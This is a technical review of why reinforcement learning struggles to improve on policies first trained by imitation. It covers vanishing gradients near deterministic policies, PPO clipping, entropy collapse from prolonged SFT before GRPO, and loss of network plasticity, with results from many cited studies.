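Suppose the arm goes right once in a thousand attempts. The average reward is then 0.7002, and the gradient for going right is 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002. If the arm chose each side half the time, the advantage of going right would be only 0.1, but the gradient would be 0.05, 250 times larger. The gradient for going left is also tiny, at −0.0002, because the arm goes left so often that the average reward is close to the reward for going left, which makes the advantage close to zero. Every part of the gradient is tiny near a deterministic policy, whether the policy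 is good or bad.

With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the arm needs about 6,300 updates to get from going right 0.1% of the time to going right half the time. If it starts at 1%, it needs about 680. Cloning avoids this slow start because the gradient of its loss for a recorded action is proportional to 1 − p(a), which is largest when the action is rare. Ten cloning updates on recordings of approaches from the right would be enough to reach the same point.

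Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for neural networks, covering both PPO and the plain gradient. The gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's answers shrinks. This happens when a near-deterministic policy keeps giving the same answer, and also when a model gives many different answers that are all equally wrong. Most PPO code uses Adam, an optimiser that scales up small gradients, but Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with a wide spread of rewards still outweigh the rest.

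### How a bad action can protect a mediocre one

With two options, the policy moves slowly but always in the right direction. A third option can make it move the wrong way. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and two starting policies that look much alike:

| | Action 1 (reward 1.0) | Action 2 (reward 0.9) | Action 3 (reward 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start A, probability | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
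| Start A, gradient | 0.042 | 0.007 | −0.050 |
| Start B, probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Start B, gradient | 0.009 | 0.038 | −0.046 |

Starts A and B have average rewards of 0.153 and 0.149, so anyone who tested two clones like these would rate them about equal. The policy gets close to optimal within 100 iterations from start A but takes more than 7,000 from start B, even with exact gradients.

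The probability of action 3 soon falls under both policies. In B, action 2 starts out five times as likely as action 1 and gains most of the probability that action 3 loses. After about 75 updates, the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 are roughly 1.6%, 93% and 5.4%, and the average reward is 0.858. Action 1 now has a larger advantage than action 2, 0.142 against 0.042. But the gradient for each action's score is its advantage times its probability, which is 0.0023 for action 1 and 0.039 for action 2, so the score of action 2 rises 17 times as fast.

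Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so action 1 can become less likely even while its score keeps rising. Its probability climbs briefly to about 3% as action 3's probability collapses, then falls to around 0.4% before recovering.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Action 2 has a positive advantage only because action 3 still drags the average below 0.9. Once action 2 dominates, action 1 starts to gain on it only when

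p(1) / p(3) ≥ (R(2) − R(3)) / (2 × (R(1) − R(2)))

which here means that action 1 must be four times as common as action 3. If action 2 paid 0.99, the ratio would have to be about 45. A nearly optimal habit is therefore especially hard to dislodge, though a policy stuck in one also loses little. For the robot arm, fumbled attempts would play the part of action 3, since every fumble makes the usual approach from the left look better than average.

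Mei and colleagues prove that the policy eventually reaches the best action. Their bound on the remaining shortfall after t updates is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has, so the guarantee is very weak if that probability ever becomes very low. Convergence can be far slower in tasks with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of updates can grow even faster than exponentially with the effective length of the task, even when the starting policy is benign and the gradients are exact. We can infer little from this worst case about how long a typical task takes.

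### What PPO's clip adds

PPO reuses each batch, so it can change an action's probability much more per batch than one small gradient step would. But with ε = 0.2, raising an action's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% before the next batch doesn't improve the clipped objective any further. If the probability grows by a factor of 1.2 with every batch, it passes 50% after 22 batches, since 0.01 × 1.2²² is about 0.55. With an upper clipping limit of 0.28, this takes 16 batches. Starting from 0.1%, it takes 35 batches with the 0.2 limit and 26 with the 0.28 limit.

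These are not strict minimums, because PPO cannot hold the ratio inside its limits, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) stresses. Twenty-two iterations is also a small part of a million-step robot run, which has nearly 500 iterations at 2,048 steps per batch. So the limit alone can't keep a policy stuck for long if the better action's ratio reaches it in every iteration.

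The more serious problem is that the amount an action's probability can change is proportional to its current value. In one iteration, an action at 60% can rise by 12 percentage points, while an action at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) argue in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* that after a bad start, this can lower the best action's probability. They analyse a simplified PPO that samples one action per round. If the reward is positive, the action's probability is multiplied by 1.2 and the increase is taken equally from the other actions. If the reward is negative, its probability is multiplied by 0.8 and the decrease is shared among the others.

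Their example has rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Three things can happen to the best action in the first round:

- The policy samples it (20% of the time), and it gains 0.04.
- The policy samples the second-best action (60%), which gains 0.12, and the best action pays half of that, 0.06.
- The policy samples the worst action (20%), which loses 0.04, and the best action receives half, 0.02.

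On average the best action loses 0.024, so its expected probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176. After six rounds it is about 0.001.

This model ignores the size of the rewards and has no baseline, so a reward of 0.5 always makes an action more likely. A critic would correct this only eventually, because the average reward starts at −9.5 and the second-best action stays above average until the worst action is about a hundred times rarer than the best. This is self-trapping again, and the clip makes it worse by letting the common action's probability change in larger steps.

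Wang and colleagues then ran standard PPO on this problem from ten random starts, for 1,000 iterations each. It got stuck on a worse action in 30% of runs, and in 20% of runs on a similar problem with continuous actions. The plain policy gradient found the best action, so they attribute the failures to PPO's clipping. Ten runs is a small sample, and the example with 7,000 iterations shows that the plain gradient can also be very slow. Still, the comparison suggests that clipping can make PPO fail where the plain gradient would eventually succeed.

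### Giving rare actions more room

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Trust Region-Guided PPO, sets a different clipping range for each action. It calculates how far each action's probability ratio could move without exceeding a chosen limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If that limit is just large enough for an action's probability to rise from 50% to 60%, an action at 1% can rise to about 4.5%.

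Tests of the new method covered six simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. It reached the target score on Hopper in 168,000 steps, against 267,000 for ordinary PPO, and on a two-legged walker in 269,000, against 454,000. It was slightly slower on Reacher, taking 201,000 steps against 178,000. Widening the clip to 0.6 for every action failed on most of the tasks. None of these runs started from a cloned policy, so they are only indirect evidence about escaping from one.

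Language models make the mismatch more extreme because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, far past the clip, although hardly any probability has moved, while a token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81 and stays within the clip range. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with clip limits 0.2 below and 0.28 above a ratio of 1, and then removed the limits for tokens with a probability below 10%.

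Removing only the upper limit kept the model's entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, until entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best. The difference between 22 and 16 iterations is therefore a poor guide to how much a wider upper clip helps in practice. Quickly lowering the probability of bad rare tokens seems to matter at least as much, although this result comes from GRPO and a base model with no SFT. *BandPO* (2026) is another method that makes the clip depend on a token's probability.

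### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus changes the gradient itself. The version that Mei and colleagues analyse adds −τ log p(a) to the reward for each action, where τ sets the bonus's strength, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. With τ = 0.1, an action with 1% probability gets an extra 0.46. At the policy that start B reaches after 75 updates, action 2's score rises 17 times as fast as the competing action's without this bonus, but only about twice as fast with it.

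Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall, measured with the bonus included, then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates instead of in proportion to 1/t. But the policy no longer converges to the best policy. With τ = 0.1 it settles at 73% for action 1 and 27% for action 2, and a larger bonus leaves it further from the best policy. Switching the bonus off later, or fading it out, can remove this bias, though they leave open how best to do it. They also note that the bonus doesn't depend on how little is known about each action, so it doesn't solve exploration.

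That weakness does more harm when nearly all the alternatives are useless. Razin and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, with PPO to answer questions about stories. The average training reward was 0.101 without an entropy bonus, and 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011 with bonuses of increasing strength. Spreading probability over every possible sentence mostly produces nonsense, whereas spreading it over only three actions gives the best one a fair share. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature didn't help either, but a round of SFT before PPO brought the reward to 0.537.

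### Weighting updates by surprise

Another way to weaken the trap is to turn down the updates that feed it. Osband proposed this in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), which multiplies each action's update by a weight between 0 and 1,

w = σ( advantage × surprisal / η )

where surprisal is −log p(a), η is a constant, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A rare action that turns out well gets a weight near 1, and a rare action that turns out badly gets a weight near 0. In the policy from start B after 75 updates, with η = 1, the weights are 0.64 for action 1, 0.50 for action 2 and 0.10 for action 3. Action 3 now does much less to make action 2 look good, and action 2's lead in speed falls from 17 times to about three.

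Mei and Osband report that the weighted method escapes from start B in far fewer iterations than the 7,000 the plain gradient needs. As they shrank the gap between the two best rewards, the plain gradient's escape time grew faster than in proportion to 1/gap, while the weighted method's grew roughly in proportion to 1/gap.

For the limiting case in which η goes to zero and every below-average action gets no weight, they prove that the time to leave the neighbourhood of a wrong policy is at most

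4K / (Δ × e) × log( p(wrong) / p(best) )

where K is the number of actions, Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the wrong favourite, and e is the total probability of everything except the favourite. The logarithm is a big improvement on an exponential wait. But e is in the denominator, so the bound still becomes long when the policy is extremely confident. With only two options, left and right, there is no worse action to remove, and near the wrong policy this version moves at practically the same speed as the plain gradient. It cures self-trapping, but the slow crawl out of a near-deterministic policy remains.

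Osband also compared the method with PPO (clip 0.2) and two other baselines on 28 simulated control tasks. The method matched or beat them throughout, with the clearest gains on tasks where exploration is hard, such as making a simulated humanoid run. These policies didn't start from behaviour cloning either.

### When states share parameters

The exact results above assume a table with separate scores for every state. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the policy in others, which can help a trapped clone. For example, if the arm already goes right often when the plug starts near the right edge, success there may raise the probability of going right from other positions, without the arm first having to make a rare attempt from each one. Shared updates can also hurt, when those from the states the policy visits most push it back towards its old behaviour.

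Mei and Osband deliberately trained a shared network to give the same wrong answer for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct digit. The final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under the plain policy gradient, but stayed flat under the weighted gradient. Each average covers 100 runs, so this is fairly solid evidence that the trap exists beyond tabular policies, at least without PPO's clip. It is weaker evidence for the theory of why the weighting helps, because no digit in this task earns less than the wrong favourite, so no worse action can help keep that favourite's probability high. The gain may come instead from the extra weight on rare successes.

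Sharing parameters between states can also make the remedy fail. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, a single parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states. The action earns +10 in one state and −100 in the other, so the best policy never takes it. The plain gradient finds this policy. The weighted gradient gives less weight to the rare −100 and settles at a probability of about 12%, for an average reward of around −5. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the update as deliberately biased, and in this example the bias leads to a worse policy than the plain gradient finds.

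It is less clear how often real clones are confident enough for this to matter. Razin and colleagues think language models are rarely near-deterministic, though long fine-tuning can bring them closer. Their controlled experiments suggest that a policy can get stuck even when it is less confident. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their guesses over several labels. For some examples, those labels did not include the one that would later earn the reward. Reinforcement learning then failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, so a lack of exploration can't have been the cause. Supervised training on the same examples succeeded quickly.

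## How prolonged imitation lowers entropy and can reverse the ranking of checkpoints

Engineers usually save several copies of a model, called checkpoints, during supervised training and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest test score. But long supervised training can raise the score while making the policy more deterministic, and a near-deterministic policy rarely tries the different actions that reinforcement learning needs to compare.

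Repetition has this effect because a language model's training data rarely contains the same state twice. A table-based clone gives each action a probability equal to its share of the recordings of that state. A few dozen tokens into a written solution, hardly any other solution in the training data begins with exactly the same text. The state then has only one recording, so the recorded token's share is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that token rises toward 100%.

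During the first epoch (one pass through the data), the model can lower its loss only by learning what the solutions have in common, but from the second epoch on it can also do so by memorising them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on maths solutions for about ten epochs and saw entropy drop markedly after each epoch.

### How well the score after SFT predicts the final result

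Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, measured the relationship by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT followed by GRPO, which took more than a million GPU hours. They varied the number of worked solutions, the number of epochs and the kind of solution, ran GRPO at least four times for each recipe, and kept the best result. The scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem.

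In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO. The two scores diverged most clearly when models were trained repeatedly on the same examples. Mistral-NeMo-12B's test score kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its score after GRPO stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. Qwen3-4B-Base scored much higher with SFT than without it, yet its score after GRPO got worse as SFT went on.

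Some repetition still helped. For the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly, probably because these solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but it often led to a lower score after GRPO than training on solutions of mixed length.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. They fitted a straight line to some of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounted for:

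| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the SFT loss on solutions that the model did not train on. It rises when the model starts to memorise, even if the test score is still improving. It is also unsuitable for comparing models trained on different kinds of solution, because part of the loss then reflects how far the held-out solutions are from the training data. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem. It requires at least 64 attempts at every problem, but that takes little compute compared with a GRPO run of up to five days.

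The second row rests on only ten models, and its figures vary widely depending on which five Kang and colleagues used for the fit. The overall pattern is more reliable, and it is less unfavourable to the SFT score than the paper's title suggests. The rank correlation between pass@1 before GRPO and the final score was between 0.69 and 0.78, so a better SFT model usually became a better final model. With pass@64 as the predictor, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.98.

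### One model trained for longer and longer

In *Quagmires*, a model could score higher because it had seen more examples or had seen the same ones more often. Aphale and Liu (2026) isolated the effect of repetition in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned two base models on the same 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with DAPO, a GRPO variant, using eight answers per group and no KL penalty. An answer earned a reward only if it passed every unit test. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

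The table shows the averages. Entropy and pass@1 are from before GRPO, and pass@10 is the highest value reached during it:

| SFT epochs | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: entropy | Pass@1 | Peak pass@10 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B: entropy | Pass@1 | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
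| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the ranking reversed, and the checkpoint with the best pass@1 had the worst result under GRPO in every seed. Across all 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed (including one at 2.9 epochs), peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with pass@1 and +0.69 with entropy.

Pass@64 before GRPO fell only slightly across the Qwen checkpoints, from 0.932 to 0.897. The longer-trained models could solve about the same problems and solved them somewhat more often per attempt. This may be why the correlation is negative here but positive in the study by Kang and colleagues, where many of the higher-scoring models had also learned from more examples.

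The ranking did not reverse for DeepSeek. All four checkpoints finished close together, and the one with the least SFT was slightly behind. Long SFT didn't steadily lower DeepSeek's entropy either. When Aphale and Liu continued SFT to 9.6 epochs with one seed, entropy moved between 0.19 and 0.28, well above Qwen's 0.120.

The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. The peaks come from tests during training, with 20 attempts at each of 40 problems. In a more thorough evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch one, a gap of 0.044 compared with 0.325 between the peaks. The extra attempts alone can't explain the smaller gap, since they make the estimate less noisy without shifting its average. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint scored highest in the thorough evaluation, at 0.643.

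That evaluation also showed that GRPO had lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint, by 0.148 for the longest-trained and by 0.017 to 0.110 for the others. So the experiment partly compares how much GRPO harmed each checkpoint. The longest-trained checkpoint still came last, but skipping GRPO would have given a better pass@10 for all of them.

### When every answer in a group fails

Aphale and Liu explain the reversal by the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and GRPO samples n answers, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If the average reward in the group is m, the variance of the rewards within the group is m − m². The expected value of m is p. The expected value of m² is p² plus the variance of m, which is p(1−p)/n for n independent answers. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance within the group:

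p − p² − p(1−p)/n = p(1−p)(n−1)/n

With eight answers, this is 0.212 for a model that succeeds 41.3% of the time, like the later DeepSeek checkpoints, and 0.017 for one that succeeds 2% of the time.

Because GRPO normally rescales the advantages within each group, a single success still produces advantages of full size (+2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure). What matters more is how many groups have no variance at all, because all their answers got the same reward. The probability of that is

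(1−p)ⁿ + pⁿ

where the first term is the chance that every answer fails and the second is the chance that every answer succeeds. For p = 0.02 and n = 8, the first term is 0.98⁸, or 85%, and the second is negligible. About 85% of groups therefore contain no success and give GRPO no signal.

Half the groups are dead in this way at p = 0.083. Larger groups help. At p = 0.02, groups of 64 answers would reduce the dead share to 27%, but would require eight times as much sampling.

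The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using the average p of a whole test set underestimates the share of dead groups. If a model solves every problem 20% of the time, 17% of its groups of eight are dead. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also succeeds on 20% of attempts, but all its groups are dead. Low entropy can move a model from the first case towards the second without changing its pass@1.

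This explains well why a collapsed model stays collapsed. In the seed that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint's pass@1 was 0.085 after 50 steps of GRPO and 0.020 after 200. At step 200, at least 85% of its groups would therefore have been dead on problems like those in the test.

It doesn't explain the start of the fall. Before GRPO, the long-trained checkpoint averaged a pass@10 of 0.700, against 0.663 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint. All ten answers to a test problem would therefore have failed 30% of the time for the long-trained model and 34% for the other, so the long-trained model began with slightly more signal. Aphale and Liu suggest that its answers became nearly identical and pass@1 then sank towards zero, but identical answers don't lower average accuracy by themselves. The model's pass@10 also recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400, which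 couldn't have happened if the policy were frozen.

### What PPO's critic changes

If all eight answers to a problem fail and PPO's critic predicted a reward of 0.1, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.1, whereas GRPO would give it zero. The PPO update makes those eight answers less likely, but it contains no information about which other answers should become more likely. If the policy always fails, the effects of a constant prediction cancel out over many samples, and the critic soon learns to predict zero.

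The critic can help more by rating unfinished answers. If it has learned from other problems that a certain intermediate step often leads to success, PPO can give that step a positive advantage on a problem the model has not yet solved, much as the robot arm earned credit for touching the rim of the socket. GRPO can't do this, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

Aphale and Liu write that PPO's baseline would "partially mask" the failure they observed. That is plausible, but they tested only the GRPO variant, and Kang and colleagues used only GRPO, so these two studies don't show whether PPO would rank the Qwen checkpoints in the same order. The theorem by Razin and colleagues does cover PPO. It shows that the gradient vanishes when a model's answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward, so some of the problem should carry over.

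### Copying solutions to problems the model can't solve

Imitation should be most valuable on problems that a model never solves by itself. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in any of 128 attempts, together with solutions, many written by people. They compared several ways of using those solutions with GRPO. In one, the model first imitated the full solutions. In another, it imitated the opening of a solution followed by a successful ending that it had written itself.

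| Training on the hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without imitation | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of openings with the model's own endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| GRPO with openings as hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |

The paper describes both imitation baselines as SFT followed by standard reinforcement learning, and both did worse than skipping SFT. Qu and colleagues found that the second baseline's entropy collapsed during GRPO and stayed low. They argue that the model kept starting its answers in nearly the same way, so it rarely reached the unusual reasoning that solves hard problems.

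Stopping SFT early didn't solve this. The model still had high entropy, but its answers followed neither its old style nor the style of the solutions, and it was a poor starting point too. Entropy evidently mattered less than whether the model could still reason coherently.

POPE puts the same openings in the prompt as hints and never trains the model to reproduce them. The model continues from the hint and sometimes succeeds, and it also practises the same problem without the hint. So on these problems the solutions contained useful information, and the harm came from training the model to copy them.

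It isn't clear how much of that harm came from lost entropy. The human solutions were written in a style quite unlike the model's own reasoning, and copying them also lowered its score on AIME 2025, a set of ordinary competition problems, from 48% to 34%. A model damaged that badly might do poorly whatever its entropy.

### A high-entropy start can end lower

Higher entropy at the start of RL does not guarantee a base model a lasting advantage over a fine-tuned one. *DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the entropy of both during GRPO on science questions, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model started at about 2.0 and the fine-tuned model at about 0.30, but the base model lost most of its lead within 20 steps. It later settled below 0.10, lower than the model that had started with SFT.

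GRPO can therefore remove entropy faster than SFT does, and high starting entropy may last for only a few dozen updates. The base model also averaged only 37.6 on four benchmarks after GRPO, against 43.8 for SFT followed by GRPO. Entropy was not the only difference between the two runs, because SFT also taught the base model knowledge from the answers of a more capable model of the same size.

*E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for models that use search engines and run code. Entropy collapsed late in training when GRPO followed SFT, but the average score was still about one point higher than with GRPO alone on each of three models (44.2 against 43.2 on the smallest). The lead is small, but it suggests that entropy collapse doesn't have to cancel the benefit of SFT.

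### Proximal SFT

Some researchers have tried to change the supervised stage itself so that it leaves more room for what follows. Zhu and colleagues borrowed PPO's clip. Their method, proximal SFT, takes the ratio r between the recorded token's probability in the model being trained and its probability in a slightly older copy, and maximises the average of

min( r, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) )

This is PPO's objective with every advantage set to 1. With ε = 0.28, if a recorded token starts at 10%, raising its probability above 12.8% doesn't improve the objective further until the algorithm replaces the older copy, which it does every few steps. A token that already has a probability above 78% can't reach the limit, so the clip acts mainly on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. In the maths data, those were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of direction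 in the reasoning.

Entropy was much smoother over ten epochs with the method than with ordinary SFT, though it is less clear which part of the method caused this. When Zhu and colleagues removed the clip, entropy stayed even higher, but the gradients became large and the test scores fluctuated, so the clip seems to mainly improve stability.

The gain after reinforcement learning was small but consistent across two models. These are averages over six maths benchmarks, with DAPO as the second stage:

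| Model | Ordinary SFT, before → after | Proximal SFT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.99 → 52.40 | 46.98 → 53.31 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.80 → 40.53 | 35.93 → 41.77 |

In both cases, the checkpoint that started DAPO about one point behind finished about one point ahead. The reversal was much larger in a test with DPO, where the task was to write answers that people would prefer. Proximal SFT scored 11.4% on the Arena-Hard benchmark before DPO and 36.4% after, while ordinary SFT went from 17.9% to 26.5%.

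Zhu and colleagues also found that their models kept more of their other abilities. After DAPO, the Qwen model scored 73.7% on an instruction-following test, against 53.9% with ordinary SFT. This is a reason to use the method even if the maths gain is too small to matter, but it also means the two starting points differed in more than entropy.

### GIFT

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, changed the target that the model learns to match. Ordinary SFT aims for a probability of 100% on the recorded token. GIFT instead starts from the base model's probabilities, multiplies that of the recorded token by e^β, and rescales everything to add up to 1. If the base model gave the recorded token probability p, the target is

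e^β p / (1 + (e^β − 1)p)

and the other tokens share the remainder in their original proportions. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the best policy has this form, with the reward divided by the penalty's strength in the exponent. GIFT treats matching the recorded token as a reward of 1 and uses β for the reciprocal of the penalty's strength. As β goes to infinity, it turns into ordinary SFT.

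Zhao and colleagues trained each model for six epochs using one of several methods, then applied GRPO, and averaged the results over six maths and programming benchmarks. One alternative, label smoothing, also softens the target, but it spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context.

| Supervised training before GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
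|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 55.06 | 34.12 |
| SFT with label smoothing | 53.01 | 30.83 |
| SFT with an entropy bonus | 56.08 | 34.31 |
| Proximal SFT | 56.33 | 35.47 |
| GIFT | 59.55 | 39.07 |

After ordinary SFT, GRPO achieved practically nothing. The Qwen model had scored 55.22 without GRPO. GIFT's lead of about 4.5 points is substantial, but more than a third of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The gain there is about three problems.

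Before GRPO, the GIFT version of Qwen was slightly behind ordinary SFT on pass@1 in maths (46.1% against 46.6%) but well ahead on pass@8 (63.2% against 58.0%). This fits the idea that GIFT had preserved more ways of reaching a solution. For Llama, the two methods were nearly level on pass@8, with GIFT at 44.9% and SFT at 44.3%, but GIFT led by five points after GRPO, so pass@8 doesn't capture what caused the difference there.

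The size of β makes it harder to attribute a clear gain to preserved diversity. Zhao and colleagues used β = 10 for Llama. A recorded token that the base model gave a probability of 0.1% then has a target of 95.7%, which leaves 4.3% for alternatives. For Qwen they used β = 20, and the same token's target is 99.9998%. By this formula, the two methods have almost the same target on all but the most improbable tokens. The benefit may come from those few tokens, where ordinary SFT moves the model furthest from its original predictions.

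### Is entropy the cause or a marker?

An attempt to restore entropy provides the strongest evidence against low entropy as the direct cause. Aphale and Liu repeated the 5.8-epoch SFT on Qwen with label smoothing, which raised the model's entropy above that of every other checkpoint. Pass@1 before GRPO tripled to 0.600, but pass@10 never rose above 0.214 during GRPO, the worst result in the study.

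They conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, since label smoothing puts the extra probability on useless tokens. But that doesn't explain why pass@1 was so high beforehand. Dead groups don't explain the failure either. At a success rate of 60%, the formula predicts that fewer than 2% of groups are dead, though the true share would be higher if the model's successes were concentrated on a few problems. Something else made the model fail within the first 50 steps. The result comes from one seed, so it is worth repeating before anyone builds on it.

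Other attempts to add entropy had little success. In the *POPE* experiments, an entropy bonus during GRPO made entropy explode, and the model solved no more of the hard problems than before. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, a KL penalty towards a reference policy, which might have kept GRPO from narrowing the policy further, lowered peak pass@10 for both the shortest-trained and the longest-trained Qwen checkpoints.

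Entropy doesn't always rank checkpoints correctly, either. In one seed, the 3.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint had higher entropy than the 2.9-epoch one (0.192 against 0.137) but still did worse under GRPO. Aphale and Liu propose treating any checkpoint below 0.18 as high-risk, which would not have flagged the 3.8-epoch checkpoint. They chose the threshold using the same checkpoints and don't expect it to hold for other models. They also measure the model's uncertainty only just before it starts to write, which leaves out its choices further into an answer.

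Proximal SFT and GIFT are the best evidence that losing entropy during imitation hurts later reinforcement learning, because they changed the supervised stage and the results after reinforcement learning improved. But besides changing entropy, both methods kept the model closer to its original behaviour, which could help by itself.

Entropy is probably a useful marker only under limited conditions, because it counts alternatives regardless of quality, while reinforcement learning benefits only from the good ones. When the same model repeats the same data, falling entropy usually means that it is losing reasonable alternatives. Entropy is much less informative for comparing models with different training, or for judging a model whose entropy has been raised artificially. Pass@k at a large k is closer to what reinforcement learning needs. It predicted results well for Kang and colleagues, but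 it barely distinguished the Qwen checkpoints that later performed so differently.

Long imitation may also leave a network less able to learn from new training signals, which neither measure would detect.

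## Loss of plasticity in networks first trained by imitation

A network's plasticity is its capacity to keep learning when its training signal changes, for example from demonstrations to rewards. Lost plasticity is easy to confuse with low entropy because both make a policy slow to improve. A low-entropy policy keeps doing the same thing and so collects little useful experience, whereas a network that has lost plasticity learns poorly even from good experience.

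Loss of plasticity and low entropy can each occur without the other. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero in every state, the unit is dead. Its output and the gradient for its incoming weights stay at zero, so training can't revive it. Suppose a whole layer is dead in a network that moves a robot arm left or right. The network then gives the same probabilities in every state, perhaps 50% each. That is the highest possible entropy for two options, yet the policy can't learn to go left in some states and right in others.

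Conversely, a policy that goes left 99.9% of the time may have a network that has lost no plasticity. Reinforcement learning would be slow, but a few supervised updates on approaches from the right would change the policy's behaviour.

### Warm starts in image classification

Earlier training can make a network less accurate on new data after later training. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then continued on the full collection. This network fitted the training images as well as one trained on all of them from random weights, but it recognised fewer new images. With the Adam optimiser, its test accuracy was 74.4%, against 78.0% from scratch. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has more categories (35.0% against 41.4%), and almost absent on SVHN, an easier collection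 of house numbers (93.5% against 93.6%). Both phases used images from the same source, and a few epochs on the first half were enough to lower accuracy on new images.

Ash and Adams tried penalising confident predictions and shrinking the weights of the last layer, which makes the outputs less certain. The gap remained in both cases, so low entropy doesn't explain this result. They closed the gap with shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies every weight by a constant λ below 1 and adds a little noise before the next phase of training. In a test where images arrived a thousand at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as restarting from random weights, and training was much faster. They suggest that the method works by balancing the gradients. In a warm-started network, new images produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrinking the weights raises the loss on the familiar ones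 again.

These networks could still easily fit the new data, so they lost accuracy on unseen images rather than the ability to learn. Warm starts often helped when the second dataset was small. The experiments are therefore a reason to check for harm after cloning, but they don't show that cloning will cause it.

### Plasticity under PPO

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a similar effect in PPO. Their agent moved through small mazes, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Training had ten rounds, and in one version each round used 100 new mazes from the same distribution. An agent that kept its weights between rounds ended up with lower rewards than one that restarted from random weights each round. Because this happened even on the mazes it was training on, the agent had lost some of its ability to learn,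 not just accuracy on new cases. The effect also appeared in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels.

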